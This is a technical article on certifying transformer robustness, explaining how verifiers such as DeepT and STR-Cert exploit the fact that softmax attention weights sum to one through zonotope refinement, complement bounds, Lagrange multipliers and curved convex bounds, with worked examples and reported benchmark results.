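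**Carrying the change over.** The verifier now solves the equality for the symbol that dropped out, ε_k, and substitutes the result into every other weight. This subtracts b_jk / R_k times r from weight j. Since R_k is by definition the sum of all the b_jk, the multiples add up to one, and the new sum of the weights is

Σ_j a_j − r = 1

for all values of the remaining symbols. In the example, a_2 does not contain ε_2, so it stays as it is, and the coefficients of ε_1 and ε_3 in the two weights are now exact opposites.

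Choosing the best multiple for each weight separately would make each range as narrow as this method allows, but the multiples would not generally add up to one, so the sum of the weights could still vary.

Which symbol the verifier removes also matters. A symbol from an earlier layer may also appear in the value vectors, so removing it from the weights alone could lose the connection between the weights and the values. A symbol for an approximation error in the softmax step appears only in the weights, so the verifier can remove it without this loss.

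**Narrowing the ranges of the symbols.** Removing ε_k also removes the requirement that ε_k lie between −1 and 1. In the example this does no harm, because −0.5 − 0.5ε_3 is always between −1 and 0. If the verifier had removed ε_3 instead, it would have substituted ε_3 = −1 − 2ε_2 and obtained

a_2 = 0.45 − 0.2ε_1 − 0.1ε_2

while a_1 kept its old form. The weights would sum to one, but a_1 could still reach 0.85 and a_2 could fall to 0.15, below its original minimum of 0.25. These values need a positive ε_2, which would put ε_3 below −1.

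To exclude them, the verifier works out from the equality how far each symbol can really move. Since r is zero, the term for ε_k has to balance all the others, so

|R_0 + R_k ε_k| ≤ Σ_{i≠k} |R_i|

Winninger and colleagues use an equivalent formula to find removable noise symbols. For ε_2, the formula gives |0.05 + 0.1ε_2| ≤ 0.05, so ε_2 lies between −1 and 0. The verifier replaces ε_2 with −0.5 + 0.5ε_4, where ε_4 is a new symbol that also ranges from −1 to 1. The weights become 0.5 + 0.2ε_1 + 0.05ε_4 and 0.5 − 0.2ε_1 − 0.05ε_4. These expressions describe the same set of pairs that removing ε_2 gave.

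Only the errors from the current softmax step can get narrower ranges in this way. The approximation rules are sound for every score vector in the zonotope, and softmax turns every score vector into weights that sum to one. So whatever values the older symbols take, some error values satisfy the equality, and the equality cannot rule out any value of an older symbol. It therefore does not restrict the input, and the φ_i of a multi-norm zonotope keep their joint limit.

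For a row with n weights and E symbols, forming r takes about nE additions and the substitution takes about as many, besides the sorting. Computing the weights requires n(n − 1) exponentials, each with its own affine expression, so the refinement is a small part of the row's computation.

Later layers benefit from the refinement without any special rule, and the gain depends on the offset in the coefficients, as it did for intervals. In the example where the scores mostly move together, the unrefined zonotope bounds the weighted sum with c = (0, 1, 2) between 0.963 and 1.038. Rewriting the second weight as one minus the others narrows this only slightly, to between 0.964 and 1.036. But with c = (100, 101, 102), the same step narrows the range from [100.629, 101.507] to [100.964, 101.036], less than a tenth of its former width.

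### Why there is no best way to rewrite three weights

With two tokens, the refined zonotope contained exactly the pairs in the original zonotope that sum to one. With three tokens, an exact match is usually impossible. The same difficulty arises in program analysis, where a condition such as "x equals y" leaves only some of the states that a zonotope describes, and the analyser has to describe those that remain. *A Logical Product Approach to Zonotope Intersection* (Ghorbal, Goubault and Putot, 2010) points out that the intersection of two zonotopes need not be a zonotope, and that there may be no best zonotope that encloses it.

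The intersection of a zonotope with the plane on which the weights sum to one is not always a zonotope. For three tokens, the plane cuts the unit cube, which is a zonotope, in a triangle. Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, because reversing the sign of every noise symbol reflects each point through the centre. A triangle lacks this symmetry, so any zonotope that contains the triangle also contains points outside it.

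There is also no smallest zonotope that contains the triangle. If a_2 and a_3 range freely from 0 to 1 and a_1 is defined as 1 − a_2 − a_3, the result is a parallelogram that contains the triangle but allows a_1 to fall to −1. Defining a_2 or a_3 in this way gives two more parallelograms. A smallest zonotope would have to fit inside all three, but they share only the triangle, which is not a zonotope.

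The same thing happens to the approximation errors in the example with three independent scores. There the equality requires

η_1 + η_2 + η_3 = −1.629

so none of the errors can exceed 0.371. This brings the largest possible value of each weight down from 1 to 0.807. The errors that remain possible form a triangle, with one corner for each token. To obtain a zonotope, the verifier has to rewrite one of the weights as one minus the other two, and the rewritten weight can then fall to −0.421 although no real weight is negative.

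The choice affects the layers above. With c = (0, 1, 2), the ranges of the weighted sum are as follows.

| Treatment of the three weights | Range of a_2 + 2a_3 |
|---|---|
| Condition not used | 0.290 to 2.710 |
| Error ranges narrowed | 0.290 to 2.131 |
| Error ranges narrowed, a_1 rewritten | 0.290 to 2.131 |
| Error ranges narrowed, a_2 rewritten | 0.290 to 1.710 |
| Error ranges narrowed, a_3 rewritten | −0.131 to 1.710 |

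Rewriting a_1 changes nothing because its coefficient is zero. Rewriting a_3 improves the upper bound but makes the lower bound worse than it was without rewriting. The best choice is the token with the middle coefficient, but a verifier that works forwards through the network does not yet know the coefficients when it reaches softmax. It can't choose by the size of the weights' own coefficients either, since by symmetry these are the same size for all three.

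The best range in the table, 0.290 to 1.710, is wider than the 0.579 to 1.421 that the greedy algorithm obtained from separate intervals. When the scores are independent and vary widely, the straight lines that bound the exponential and the reciprocal lose more precision than shared noise symbols recover. But when the scores move together, the zonotope's range of 0.964 to 1.036 is far narrower than 0.636 to 1.364, the best range any method could prove from the score box alone.

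### Keeping the equality as a constraint

A verifier can avoid choosing a weight to rewrite by storing the equality alongside the zonotope. This makes it a constrained zonotope, in which the noise symbols must satisfy linear equations as well as their usual limits. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) describes a verification tool that can attach linear constraints to a zonotope and uses Lagrange multipliers to compute bounds.

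A Lagrange multiplier plays the same role as v in the refinement. Let x = g_0 + Σ_i g_i ε_i be any quantity that the verifier wants to bound. For every v,

x ≥ g_0 − v R_0 − Σ_i |g_i − v R_i|

and the largest value of the right-hand side is the best lower bound. Winninger and colleagues prove this for any number of constraints, with one multiplier for each. With a single equality and ordinary noise symbols, the best bound is exact.

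The advantage over rewriting is that the verifier can choose v after x is known, and can choose a different v for the upper bound. In the three-token example, the lower bound on a_2 + 2a_3 is tightest at v = 0 and the upper bound at v = 2, which gives a range of 0.290 to 1.710. This range matches the best row of the table, and no one has to guess which weight to rewrite.

The drawback is that each row of attention adds a constraint, so a transformer with 12 layers, 12 heads and 128 tokens would accumulate 18,432 of them. Every later bound would then require a search over up to that many multipliers. Winninger and colleagues run such a search with the kind of gradient-based optimiser used to train neural networks. They can safely stop early because any multipliers give a sound bound, but it may be poor. They warn that large multipliers inflate the result when there are around a thousand noise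 symbols, and recommend very small optimisation steps. Their method also allows symbols that can only be −1 or 1, which makes exact bounds much harder to compute. They conclude that constrained zonotopes of this kind need more work before anyone can use them to verify large language models.

For program analysis, Ghorbal and colleagues combine the zonotope with a second description, which can be as simple as a set of intervals or as detailed as a general polyhedron. The choice determines how much computation the constraints require. Narrowing a symbol's range, as in the third step of the refinement, corresponds to the simplest choice, intervals. It stores only two numbers per symbol, and rescaling the symbol then gives an ordinary zonotope.

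DeepT's zonotopes likewise carry no list of constraints from one layer to the next. The refinement uses the equality to adjust the coefficients and the ranges of the symbols, and any information from the equality that these cannot express is lost.

### What DeepT's published results measure

Bonaert and colleagues report that DeepT's certified distances (radii) are on average 28 times as large as those of the best earlier verifier. The baseline in the DeepT code is CROWN-BaF, Shi and colleagues' linear bound propagation method.

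The two verifiers differ in much more than their use of the sum-to-one condition. DeepT replaces linear bounds with multi-norm zonotopes, which describe a Euclidean ball exactly, and it has its own rules for dot products. It also computes softmax from score differences, which removes the product step and cancels shared noise before the refinement. The factor of 28 measures the combined effect of all these differences.

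Running DeepT with and without the refinement on the same networks and sentences, then comparing the certified radii and running times, would show how much the refinement contributes. Neither the paper's abstract nor the code's documentation gives the results of such an ablation, so these two sources do not establish how much of the 28-fold gain comes from the refinement. According to the documentation, repeating all the experiments requires a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, but 11 GB is enough for those that use only CROWN-BaF and a faster variant of DeepT.

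DeepT also certified long sentences in which an attacker may replace every word with a synonym. A sentence of 20 words with two synonyms for each has 3^20 versions, about 3.5 billion. Bonaert and colleagues found that DeepT certified a high share of the sentences they tested, and that checking every version one by one would have taken 100 to 1,000 times as long. This result, too, is for the whole system.

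## How can verifiers based on linear bounds enforce the condition?

Linear bound propagation gives each neuron one lower and one upper bound, both linear functions of earlier neurons, so it cannot express an equality among weights in the same layer. Suppose a verifier bounds each weight in a row by p_j(s) ≤ a_j ≤ q_j(s), where s is the vector of scores. For a given s, these bounds allow the weights to sum to anything from Σ p_j(s) to Σ q_j(s). Both sums could equal one only if every lower bound equaled its upper bound. That would make softmax linear, which it is not, so no choice of linear bounds can enforce the condition.

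Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, call bounds of this kind single-neuron relaxations. A multi-neuron bound is a linear inequality that involves several activations at once, and the sum-to-one equality amounts to two such inequalities. Multi-neuron bounds are tighter, but finding them takes a lot of computation. The scheme they use requires 4 extra inequalities for two neurons and 72 for four. When they generated these inequalities for a few selected neurons, their verifier solved 301 of 344 robustness queries, compared with 202 using single-neuron bounds alone. With inequalities for nearly all neurons, it solved only 94 within the time limit.

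Softmax is an easier case because the equality is known in advance, so the verifier only needs a way to use it during propagation.

### The complement bound

The simplest remedy, the complement bound, keeps the format. It is the inequality from above that cannot tighten exact ranges but can tighten loose ones:

a_k ≤ 1 − Σ_{j≠k} L_j.

If three attention weights have intervals [0.2, 0.9], [0.15, 0.5] and [0.15, 0.5], the last two sum to at least 0.3, so the first upper bound falls from 0.9 to 0.7. The other five bounds don't change. For example, the same argument limits the second weight to 0.65, which is weaker than its existing bound of 0.5. A second pass would change nothing, because the new intervals are already the exact ranges the weights can take when they sum to one and stay within the old intervals.

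The complement bound achieves only part of the tightening that the sum-to-one condition allows. With c = (2, 1, 0), it lowers the upper bound on the weighted sum from 2.3 to 1.9, but the largest value that satisfies both the intervals and the condition is 1.55.

A verifier can also apply the argument to linear functions:

a_k ≤ 1 − Σ_{j≠k} p_j(s)

For the three tokens with scores between −0.5 and 0.5, Shi and colleagues' rules gave the lower function 0.220 + 0.094 s_j − 0.050 r_j, where r_j is the sum of the other two scores. Subtracting two of these from one gives

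a_1 ≤ 0.561 + 0.100 s_1 − 0.044 (s_2 + s_3)

which never exceeds 0.655, whereas the original upper function reached 1.032. The new function is not lower everywhere, however. When the first score is −0.5 and the others are 0.5, it allows 0.47 and the original allows 0.27. Linear bound propagation has room for only one upper function per weight, so the verifier has to choose between them or take a weighted average, which is also a sound bound.

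### Defining one weight as one minus the others

*STR-Cert* enforces the whole equality and gives up the bounds of one weight in return. After softmax it adds a linear layer that copies every weight except a_k and defines that one as

a_k = 1 − Σ_{j≠k} a_j.

The lower and upper functions of this new neuron are identical, so back-substitution passes through it without loss. A weighted sum becomes

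c·a = c_k + Σ_{j≠k} (c_j − c_k) a_j

and the verifier then bounds the remaining weights one by one. For this step *STR-Cert* uses the linear softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues. Any offset that all the coefficients share cancels in the differences c_j − c_k.

The cost is that nothing now keeps a_k within its own interval. The other weights confine it only to

1 − Σ_{j≠k} U_j ≤ a_k ≤ 1 − Σ_{j≠k} L_j.

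The width of this implied range is the sum of the widths of the other intervals. *STR-Cert* therefore chooses the k whose own interval is widest, which makes the implied range as narrow as possible.

For the intervals [0.2, 0.9], [0.15, 0.5] and [0.15, 0.5], the rule picks the first weight, whose implied range is 0 to 0.7. The substitution tightens the upper bound from 0.9 to 0.7 but loosens the lower bound from 0.2 to 0. If the other two upper bounds were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the implied range would be 0.2 to 0.7, and the substitution would loosen neither bound.

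With exact softmax ranges, the implied range always contains the original interval, so the substitution loses precision unless the two are equal, as they are with two tokens. DeepT also rewrites one weight in terms of the others, but it can first narrow the ranges of its noise symbols, which linear bounds don't have.

### Tests on text recognition

*STR-Cert* certifies three models that read words in images. An image is certified if no change of up to ε in each pixel can alter the predicted text. One model is a five-layer Vision Transformer with about 700,000 parameters, which cuts the image into patches and treats them as tokens. The other two combine convolutional and recurrent networks and have about 500,000 parameters each. One of these two uses attention to decode the text, while the other has no softmax layer to refine.

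The test images come from six public collections: IIIT5K, IC13, IC15, SVT, SVTP and CUTE. They include words from web searches, street signs, curved text and pictures from a wearable camera. The table gives certification rates with the refinement, as a percentage of the first 200 images in each collection that the model read correctly.

| Collection | Vision Transformer, ε = 0.003 | Vision Transformer, ε = 0.005 | Attention decoder, ε = 0.003 | Attention decoder, ε = 0.005 |
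|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIIT5K | 75.0 | 57.5 | 68.0 | 39.0 |
| IC13 | 87.0 | 74.5 | 82.0 | 52.0 |
| IC15 | 58.5 | 41.0 | 35.0 | 11.0 |
| SVT | 65.5 | 58.5 | 42.5 | 19.0 |
| SVTP | 61.5 | 43.0 | 58.0 | 21.5 |
| CUTE | 79.5 | 58.0 | 73.0 | 33.0 |

Certification took an average of 14 seconds per image for the Vision Transformer and 92 seconds for the attention decoder, whose recurrent layers are hard to bound. Using six transformer layers instead of five lowers the rate on IC13 at ε = 0.005 from 74.5% to 59.5%.

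These rates describe the whole system, but *STR-Cert* also tests the refinement by itself. The first test uses a small network with two hidden layers, a softmax and a final layer that computes one weighted sum. For each softmax size from 2 to 30 inputs, the test measures the gap between the upper and lower bounds on the output for 1,000 networks with random final layers and random inputs. The refinement made the gap considerably smaller, even for the larger sizes.

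The second test compares certification rates with and without the refinement on the two text-recognition models that use softmax. The refinement raised the rate for both models on all six collections. *STR-Cert* plots this comparison as an average over the collections and tabulates only the refined rates, so the table above does not show the gain from the refinement.

### The substitution fixes a Lagrange multiplier

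Linear programming duality explains when the substitution helps. As with the greedy bound, the verifier can subtract a number t from every coefficient, bound the weights separately and add t back. This gives the lower bound

g(t) = t + Σ_{c_j>t} (c_j − t) L_j + Σ_{c_j<t} (c_j − t) U_j

which is sound for every t. The number t is the Lagrange multiplier of the sum-to-one equality. Strong duality for linear programs guarantees that the largest g(t) equals the smallest c·a among weights that lie in their intervals and sum to one.

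Replacing a_k removes it from the weighted sum, as setting t = c_k does, so the substitution computes g(c_k). Bounding each weight separately, without the equality, gives g(0). The results below are for the three-token example, where every weight lies between 0.155 and 0.576 and c = (0, 1, 2).

| Weight replaced | Multiplier t | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.466 | 1.728 |
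| First | 0 | 0.466 | 1.728 |
| Second | 1 | 0.579 | 1.421 |
| Third | 2 | 0.272 | 1.534 |

Replacing the second weight gives the best lower bound available under the condition, the same 0.579 that the greedy algorithm finds. Replacing the third gives a worse lower bound than ignoring the condition. With the third weight replaced, the minimum puts the first two weights at 0.576 each, so the third has to be 1 − 1.152 = −0.152 for the weights to sum to one, even though a softmax weight can't be negative. Its coefficient of 2 then lowers the weighted sum to 0.272.

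The slope of g shows which way to move t, and equals one minus the total of the weights that attain the minimum. In the example, those weights add up to less than one for t between 0 and 1, where the slope is 0.113, and to more than one for t between 1 and 2, where it is −0.308. The function g consists of straight pieces that meet at the coefficients, and its slope never increases. It therefore reaches its maximum at one of the coefficients, so some choice of k always gives the best lower bound.

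The best upper bound may need a different k from the best lower bound. Suppose four tokens have scores that all lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and c = (0, 1, 2, 3). Replacing the second weight gives the best lower bound, 0.852, and replacing the third gives the best upper bound, 2.148. A verifier that adds one fixed layer after softmax must replace the same weight for both bounds, so it cannot obtain both of these values.

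### Choosing k before the coefficients are known

The rule in *STR-Cert* uses only the intervals, but the best k also depends on c. In the three-token example, all the intervals have the same width, so the rule ranks the three weights equally, although one choice is best and another is harmful.

The rule can also pick the wrong weight when the widths differ. Let the first score range from −1 to 1 and the other two from −0.5 to 0.5. The exact range is 0.100 to 0.691 for the first weight and 0.122 to 0.629 for the other two, so the rule replaces the first. If c turns out to be (2, 0, 1), this gives a lower bound of 0.114, compared with 0.323 from separate bounds and 0.472 from replacing the third weight. The upper bound improves from 2.011 with separate bounds to 1.634, but this doesn't help a verifier that needs a lower bound on the margin.

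There is still a case for choosing the widest interval. For a given t, the distance between the upper and lower bounds on the weighted sum is

Σ_j |c_j − t| (U_j − L_j).

This is smallest when t is the weighted median of the coefficients, with the interval widths as the weights. If one interval accounts for at least half of the total width, its coefficient is a weighted median whatever c is, and the rule gives the narrowest range possible for any t. Loose intervals can include one that wide, but exact softmax ranges seldom do. Exact ranges satisfy U_k + Σ_{j≠k} L_j ≤ 1 and L_k + Σ_{j≠k} U_j ≥ 1, and subtracting the second inequality from the first shows that no interval is wider than all the others combined. In the example above, the widest interval has only 37% of the total width.

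The refinement nevertheless never lowered a certification rate. A shared offset in the coefficients may be part of the reason, because it loosens separate bounds but not substituted ones. In the three-token example, once the offset exceeds about 0.36, even the worst choice, replacing the third weight, gives a better lower bound than separate bounds do. With c = (100, 101, 102), it gives 100.272, compared with 47.1 for separate bounds. Certification rates are also a coarse measure, because a looser bound lowers the rate only if it turns a positive margin bound negative.

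The coefficients in the random test networks need not share an offset. If they are independent and uniform between −1 and 1, they differ from each other by 2/3 on average and from zero by 1/2. With the intervals fixed, replacing the weight that has the widest interval therefore narrows the range on average only if that interval makes up more than a quarter of the total width. Whether a random test shows a gain thus depends on how unevenly the total width is divided among the softmax intervals.

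A verifier can compute the lower bound both with and without the substitution and keep the larger one, since both are sound. This roughly doubles the work at that step but rules out a loss like the one in the example.

### Choosing the multiplier during the backward pass

A verifier that works backwards from the margin does not have to fix k in advance. Rezazadeh and Davoodi point out that when the backward pass reaches a row of attention, it has already reduced the later layers to a fixed coefficient vector, but that existing verifiers relax softmax without using this vector. The verifier can sort the coefficients and pick the best t for each row and each quantity it bounds, such as the margin against each wrong class. A k fixed during the forward pass has to work for all of them.

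The best t for intervals may not give the best final bound, because the verifier usually continues back to the input with linear functions of the scores. Subtracting t from the coefficients can change their signs, which determine which of the two linear functions the verifier substitutes for each weight. The slopes of these functions affect how well terms cancel in earlier layers. The t from the interval problem is still a sound starting point, and the verifier can adjust it by gradient steps.

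Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022) developed GCP-CROWN in *General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification*. This bound-propagation method accepts any set of linear constraints on the neurons, including constraints that link different layers. To use a constraint G·x ≤ d in a lower bound, it chooses a multiplier β ≥ 0, adds βG to the coefficients of x and subtracts βd from the constant. Every nonnegative β gives a sound bound, so the verifier can improve β by gradient ascent and stop at any time.

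An equality is two opposite inequalities, each with a nonnegative multiplier. The difference between the multipliers is a single number t, which can have either sign. For the sum-to-one condition, the verifier subtracts t from every coefficient in the row and adds t to the constant, as in g(t).

Zhang and colleagues derive their bounds for networks with ReLU activations, which compute max(0, x). A transformer version would need linear bounds for softmax instead of ReLU, but it would add the constraint in the same way.

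According to Zhang and colleagues, bound propagation can be 100 to 1,000 times faster than a general linear programming solver, especially on large networks. With constraints from a mixed integer programming solver, GCP-CROWN solved every instance of the oval20 benchmark in less than five seconds on average. On the harder oval21, it verified twice as many instances as the best tool in the 2021 verification competition. These results, which come from ReLU networks, show that multipliers work well in bound propagation but do not measure how much the sum-to-one condition helps.

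### Networks whose inputs lie in a simplex

Attention weights are also inputs to the layers that follow. *Overcoming the Convex Barrier for Simplex Inputs* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) studies networks whose inputs are nonnegative and sum to at most one, such as the word frequencies in a text. These inputs form a simplex that contains the triangle on which attention weights lie, the origin, and all the points between them.

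Consider a neuron y = σ(w·x + b) with such an input x, where σ is convex, as ReLU is. A convex function on a simplex lies below the flat surface through its values at the corners, so

y ≤ σ(b) + Σ_i x_i (σ(w_i + b) − σ(b)).

Singh and colleagues prove that this inequality and y ≥ σ(w·x + b) together describe the convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains every actual input-output pair. This description needs only one upper inequality, whereas the known description for inputs in a box needs exponentially many.

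One of their examples is the neuron y = max(0, 2x_1 + x_2 − 1.25). Its value is 0.75 at the corner (1, 0) and zero at the other two corners, so the new bound is y ≤ 0.75x_1. The usual ReLU bound, which uses only the range of 2x_1 + x_2 − 1.25, is y ≤ 0.75x_1 + 0.375x_2. At the corner (0, 1), where the neuron outputs zero, the usual bound still allows 0.375.

To extend the constraint to the next layer, Singh and colleagues compute the largest possible sum of a layer's activations and divide the activations by it, so the next layer's inputs also sum to at most one. The sum is a convex function, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the input region. The solver takes a weighted average of the old and new upper bounds and adjusts the averaging weights by gradient ascent.

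The following tests used networks without attention. In the tests on image classifiers, the attacker could change the pixels by a limited total amount. On MNIST, the solver verified 44.6% of all test images with the new bound and 31.0% without it. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the bound raised the verified share by up to 14.4 percentage points. A third test used a network that classifies food from a photograph and a recipe, and let the attacker replace the recipe with any text from a fixed vocabulary. The bound raised the verified share in that test from 17.9% to 42.2%.

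*SDP-CROWN* (2025) does something similar for neurons whose values lie in a Euclidean ball. It computes the constant term of a linear bound over the ball, where ordinary bound propagation uses the surrounding box. With n neurons, this can tighten the bound by a factor of up to √n.

Applied after attention with fixed value vectors, the inequality of Singh and colleagues would give

max(0, c·a + b) ≤ Σ_j a_j max(0, c_j + b).

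The right-hand side is also a weighted sum of attention weights, so a verifier could bound it in the same way as c·a. If the value vectors change with the input, replacing each c_j with an upper bound keeps the inequality sound.

The gain depends on how much the weights can vary. Take max(0, c·a − 1) with c = (0, 1, 2), so that the right-hand side is a_3. If the weights can lie anywhere on the triangle, the new bound at equal weights is 0.333 and the usual ReLU bound is 0.5. But if each weight lies between 0.155 and 0.576, the new bound can reach 0.576, while the greedy range for c·a limits the neuron to 0.421. The new bound is looser here because it uses the corners of the whole triangle, which the weights cannot reach. Averaging the two upper bounds, as the solver does, lets the verifier benefit from whichever is tighter.

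Including the origin can also make the bounds less precise. With c = (100, 101, 102), a sum of at most one allows c·a to lie between 0 and 102, while a sum of exactly one restricts it to between 100 and 102. A verifier for attention should therefore leave out the origin when it computes such ranges.

Most transformers do not satisfy the assumptions behind the inequality. The block after attention usually receives the sum of several heads' outputs and the token's own earlier vector, so its input is not a mixture with a single set of weights. Many transformers also use GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU but not convex. The inequality also does not bound softmax, because the scores do not lie in a simplex and each attention weight depends on all of them. A verifier would still need separate bounds to relate the weights to the scores.

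## Do tighter convex bounds on softmax replace the condition?

Bounds on single attention weights can be much tighter than those that Shi and colleagues obtained by relaxing softmax one step at a time. Wei and colleagues derived the best-known of these tighter bounds, and verifiers certify many more inputs with them. The bounds do not replace the sum-to-one condition, however, because they still let the total of the weights vary, and a large shared offset in the coefficients turns even a small variation into a large error. A verifier would have little need for the condition if the bounds were tight enough to keep the total very close to one.

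### Curved bounds from two decompositions

A convex optimiser can use nonlinear bounds as long as the lower bound is a convex function of the scores and the upper bound is a concave one, because the region between them is then convex.

Take the first weight in a row and write d_j = s_j − s_1. Then

a_1 = 1 / D, with D = 1 + Σ_{j≠1} exp(d_j).

Over the score box, D ranges from 1/U_1 to 1/L_1, where L_1 and U_1 are the ends of the weight's exact range.

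The exponential-reciprocal bounds follow this formula. An exponential lies below its chord, the straight line through its two endpoints. Replacing every exponential in D with its chord gives a linear function C that is never smaller than D. The reciprocal also lies below its own chord between 1/U_1 and 1/L_1. Together these facts give

1/C ≤ a_1 ≤ U_1 + L_1 − U_1 L_1 D.

The left side is convex because it is the reciprocal of a positive linear function. The right side is concave because D is convex and has a negative coefficient.

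The log-sum-exp bounds start from the logarithm of the weight, log a_1 = −log D. The function log D is convex in the scores, so −log D is already concave and needs no approximation in the upper bound. Only the final exponential, which turns log a_1 back into a_1, has to be replaced by a chord:

a_1 ≤ L_1 + (U_1 − L_1) × (−log D − log L_1) / (log U_1 − log L_1)

For the lower bound, Wei and colleagues return to the first form of softmax and replace the exponentials in the denominator with chords h_k:

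a_1 ≥ exp(s_1) / Σ_k h_k(s_k)

These chords are shorter than the chords in C, and so stay closer to the curve, because they span the interval of one score rather than the wider interval of a difference between two scores.

In the three-token example, each score lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and every weight is one third at the centre of the box. The table compares the bounds at that point. Wei and colleagues built the "stepwise linear" bounds by combining the better parts of Shi and colleagues' method and DeepT's.

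| Bounds | Lower bound | Upper bound | Total of three lower bounds | Total of three upper bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant (exact range) | 0.155 | 0.576 | 0.466 | 1.728 |
| Stepwise linear | 0.227 | 0.689 | 0.681 | 2.068 |
| Exponential-reciprocal | 0.245 | 0.463 | 0.734 | 1.389 |
| Log-sum-exp | 0.296 | 0.400 | 0.887 | 1.201 |

The log-sum-exp bounds reduce the width of each weight's range from 0.42 to 0.10, but they still allow the three weights to add up to anything between 0.89 and 1.20.

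### Which bounds are provably tighter

Wei and colleagues prove that, for any number of tokens and at every point of the score box, the upper bounds are ordered as in the last three rows of the table, with the log-sum-exp bound the tightest and the stepwise linear bound the loosest. The two curved bounds are both weighted averages of L_1 and U_1. The exponential-reciprocal bound sets the weights by the position of D between its smallest and largest values, and the log-sum-exp bound sets them by the position of log D. Because the logarithm rises steeply at first and then flattens, log D is always at least as far through its range as D is. The log-sum-exp bound therefore gives U_1 no more weight than the exponential-reciprocal bound does.

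Among the lower bounds, the exponential-reciprocal bound is always at least as tight as the stepwise linear one. The log-sum-exp bound is proven to be tighter than the exponential-reciprocal bound only for two tokens, and the proof uses a special version of it. With two tokens, −log D depends on a single difference, so one chord is enough to bound it from below. This gives a lower bound that is a weighted geometric mean of L_1 and U_1. The exponential-reciprocal bound is the harmonic mean with the same weights, which never exceeds the geometric mean.

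With three tokens the order can reverse. Let the first score range from 2.5 to 3.5 and the other two from −0.5 to 0.5. At the centre of this box the first weight is 0.909. The exponential-reciprocal lower bound is 0.867, but the log-sum-exp bound is only 0.807. The log-sum-exp bound is looser because it keeps the true value of exp(s_1) in the numerator but replaces it in the denominator, where it is the largest term, with a chord 13% above it at the centre.

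For such cases, Wei and colleagues give a shifted version of the log-sum-exp bound, which subtracts the score with the highest midpoint from all the others before drawing the chords. When that score is s_1, the shifted bound is identical to the exponential-reciprocal bound, so it is also 0.867 in the example.

They measured how often the order matters on random rows of 2 to 128 tokens. They drew softmax outputs at random, converted them to scores and let each score vary by up to 1 in either direction. For each setting, they generated 100 boxes and tested 1,000 points in each. The gap between the upper bound and the true weight was about half as large for log-sum-exp as for exponential-reciprocal, almost regardless of the number of tokens. For lower bounds on small weights in rows of 16 tokens, the better of the two log-sum-exp versions shrank the gap by a factor of at least 2.5. The gap did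 not shrink for a weight that averaged more than about 0.9, as the example suggests.

### Why it is better to linearise once

Linear bound propagation cannot use a curve directly. Any tangent plane to a convex lower bound is also a sound lower bound, however, and any tangent plane to a concave upper bound is a sound upper bound. A verifier can therefore build the curved bound for the whole of softmax and linearise it once at the end. At the centre of the three-token box, the tangent planes to the log-sum-exp bounds are

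0.296 + 0.205 s_1 − 0.091 (s_2 + s_3) ≤ a_1 ≤ 0.400 + 0.214 s_1 − 0.107 (s_2 + s_3).

The stepwise method linearises the exponentials first, and the error from that step spoils the next one. In the example, the tangents to the exponentials show only that D is at least 1, although its real minimum is 1.736. The chord for the reciprocal then has to start at a height of 1 instead of 0.576. The verifier also puts the tangents themselves into this chord in place of D, and since they underestimate D, they raise the upper bound again. The result is

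a_1 ≤ 0.689 + 0.311 s_1 − 0.155 (s_2 + s_3).

The tangent plane to the exponential-reciprocal upper bound uses the same decomposition but linearises once:

a_1 ≤ 0.463 + 0.179 s_1 − 0.090 (s_2 + s_3)

It is lower by at least 0.09 everywhere in the box.

The gain is smaller for lower bounds. The stepwise lower bound in the example is already a tangent plane to 1/C, touching the curve at C = 3.22, while C is 4.09 at the centre of the box. Linearising once, instead of at each step, only allows a better choice of tangent point. This fits the random tests, in which the stepwise lower bound was better than a constant and the curved exponential-reciprocal bound was only slightly better than the stepwise one.

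The stepwise upper bound did much worse in those tests. Its average gap to small weights, already at least ten times that of the constant bound with 16 tokens, was more than 100 times as large with 128. Wei and colleagues trace this to the rule that keeps the tangents to the exponentials from falling below zero. When a difference d_j ranges from m_j upwards over a wide enough interval, the rule places the point of contact at m_j + 1. If this happens for every token, the upper bound becomes

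1 − L_1 Σ_{j≠1} exp(m_j + 1) (d_j − m_j).

Where all the differences are at their minimum, the bound equals 1, which no attention weight can exceed anyway. The bound improves on the constant U_1 only where the sum exceeds (1 − U_1)/L_1. In the three-token example, d_2 + d_3 ranges from −2 to 2 and must be at least 0.73. For a weight that is always small, L_1 is tiny, and the sum may not reach the threshold anywhere in the box.

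The rule takes effect once the range of a difference exceeds about 1.75. In the random tests, scores that varied by 1 in either direction gave differences with a range of 4. When Wei and colleagues reduced the variation to 0.2, the range fell to 0.8, and the stepwise upper bound did improve on the constant.

Tangent planes are also looser than the curved bounds everywhere except at the point of contact. In the example, the log-sum-exp upper bound equals 0.576 at the corner where the first weight is largest, but its tangent plane reaches 0.614 there. In the random tests, the tangent planes for upper bounds on large weights and lower bounds on small ones never reduced the average gap below about 30% of the constant bound's gap. The curved bounds reduced it much further.

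### An experiment that always uses the condition

Wei and colleagues applied their bounds to two verification problems, and only one uses the sum-to-one condition. That problem concerns deep ensembles, groups of networks whose predicted probabilities are averaged to estimate uncertainty better. Here softmax is the last layer, and its outputs are class probabilities instead of attention weights.

Wei and colleagues study how bad an ensemble's uncertainty estimate can get when an attacker changes each pixel by up to ε. One measure of the estimate's quality is the negative log-likelihood, −log p, where p is the probability that the ensemble gives to the correct class. They encode the networks as a convex program, with linear constraints for the ReLU layers and their own curved bounds for softmax, and require each network's probabilities to be nonnegative and sum to one.

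This requirement changes which bounds matter. The negative log-likelihood depends only on the correct class, so without it the upper bounds on the other classes would have no effect on the answer. With it, they push up the probability of the correct class:

p_correct ≥ 1 − Σ_{k≠correct} (upper bound on p_k)

According to the proof above about exact single-weight ranges, the condition cannot tighten the range of one softmax output over a whole score box. In the convex program, however, the ReLU constraints may exclude the corners of the box. The bounds are not exact at the remaining points, and the condition can help there.

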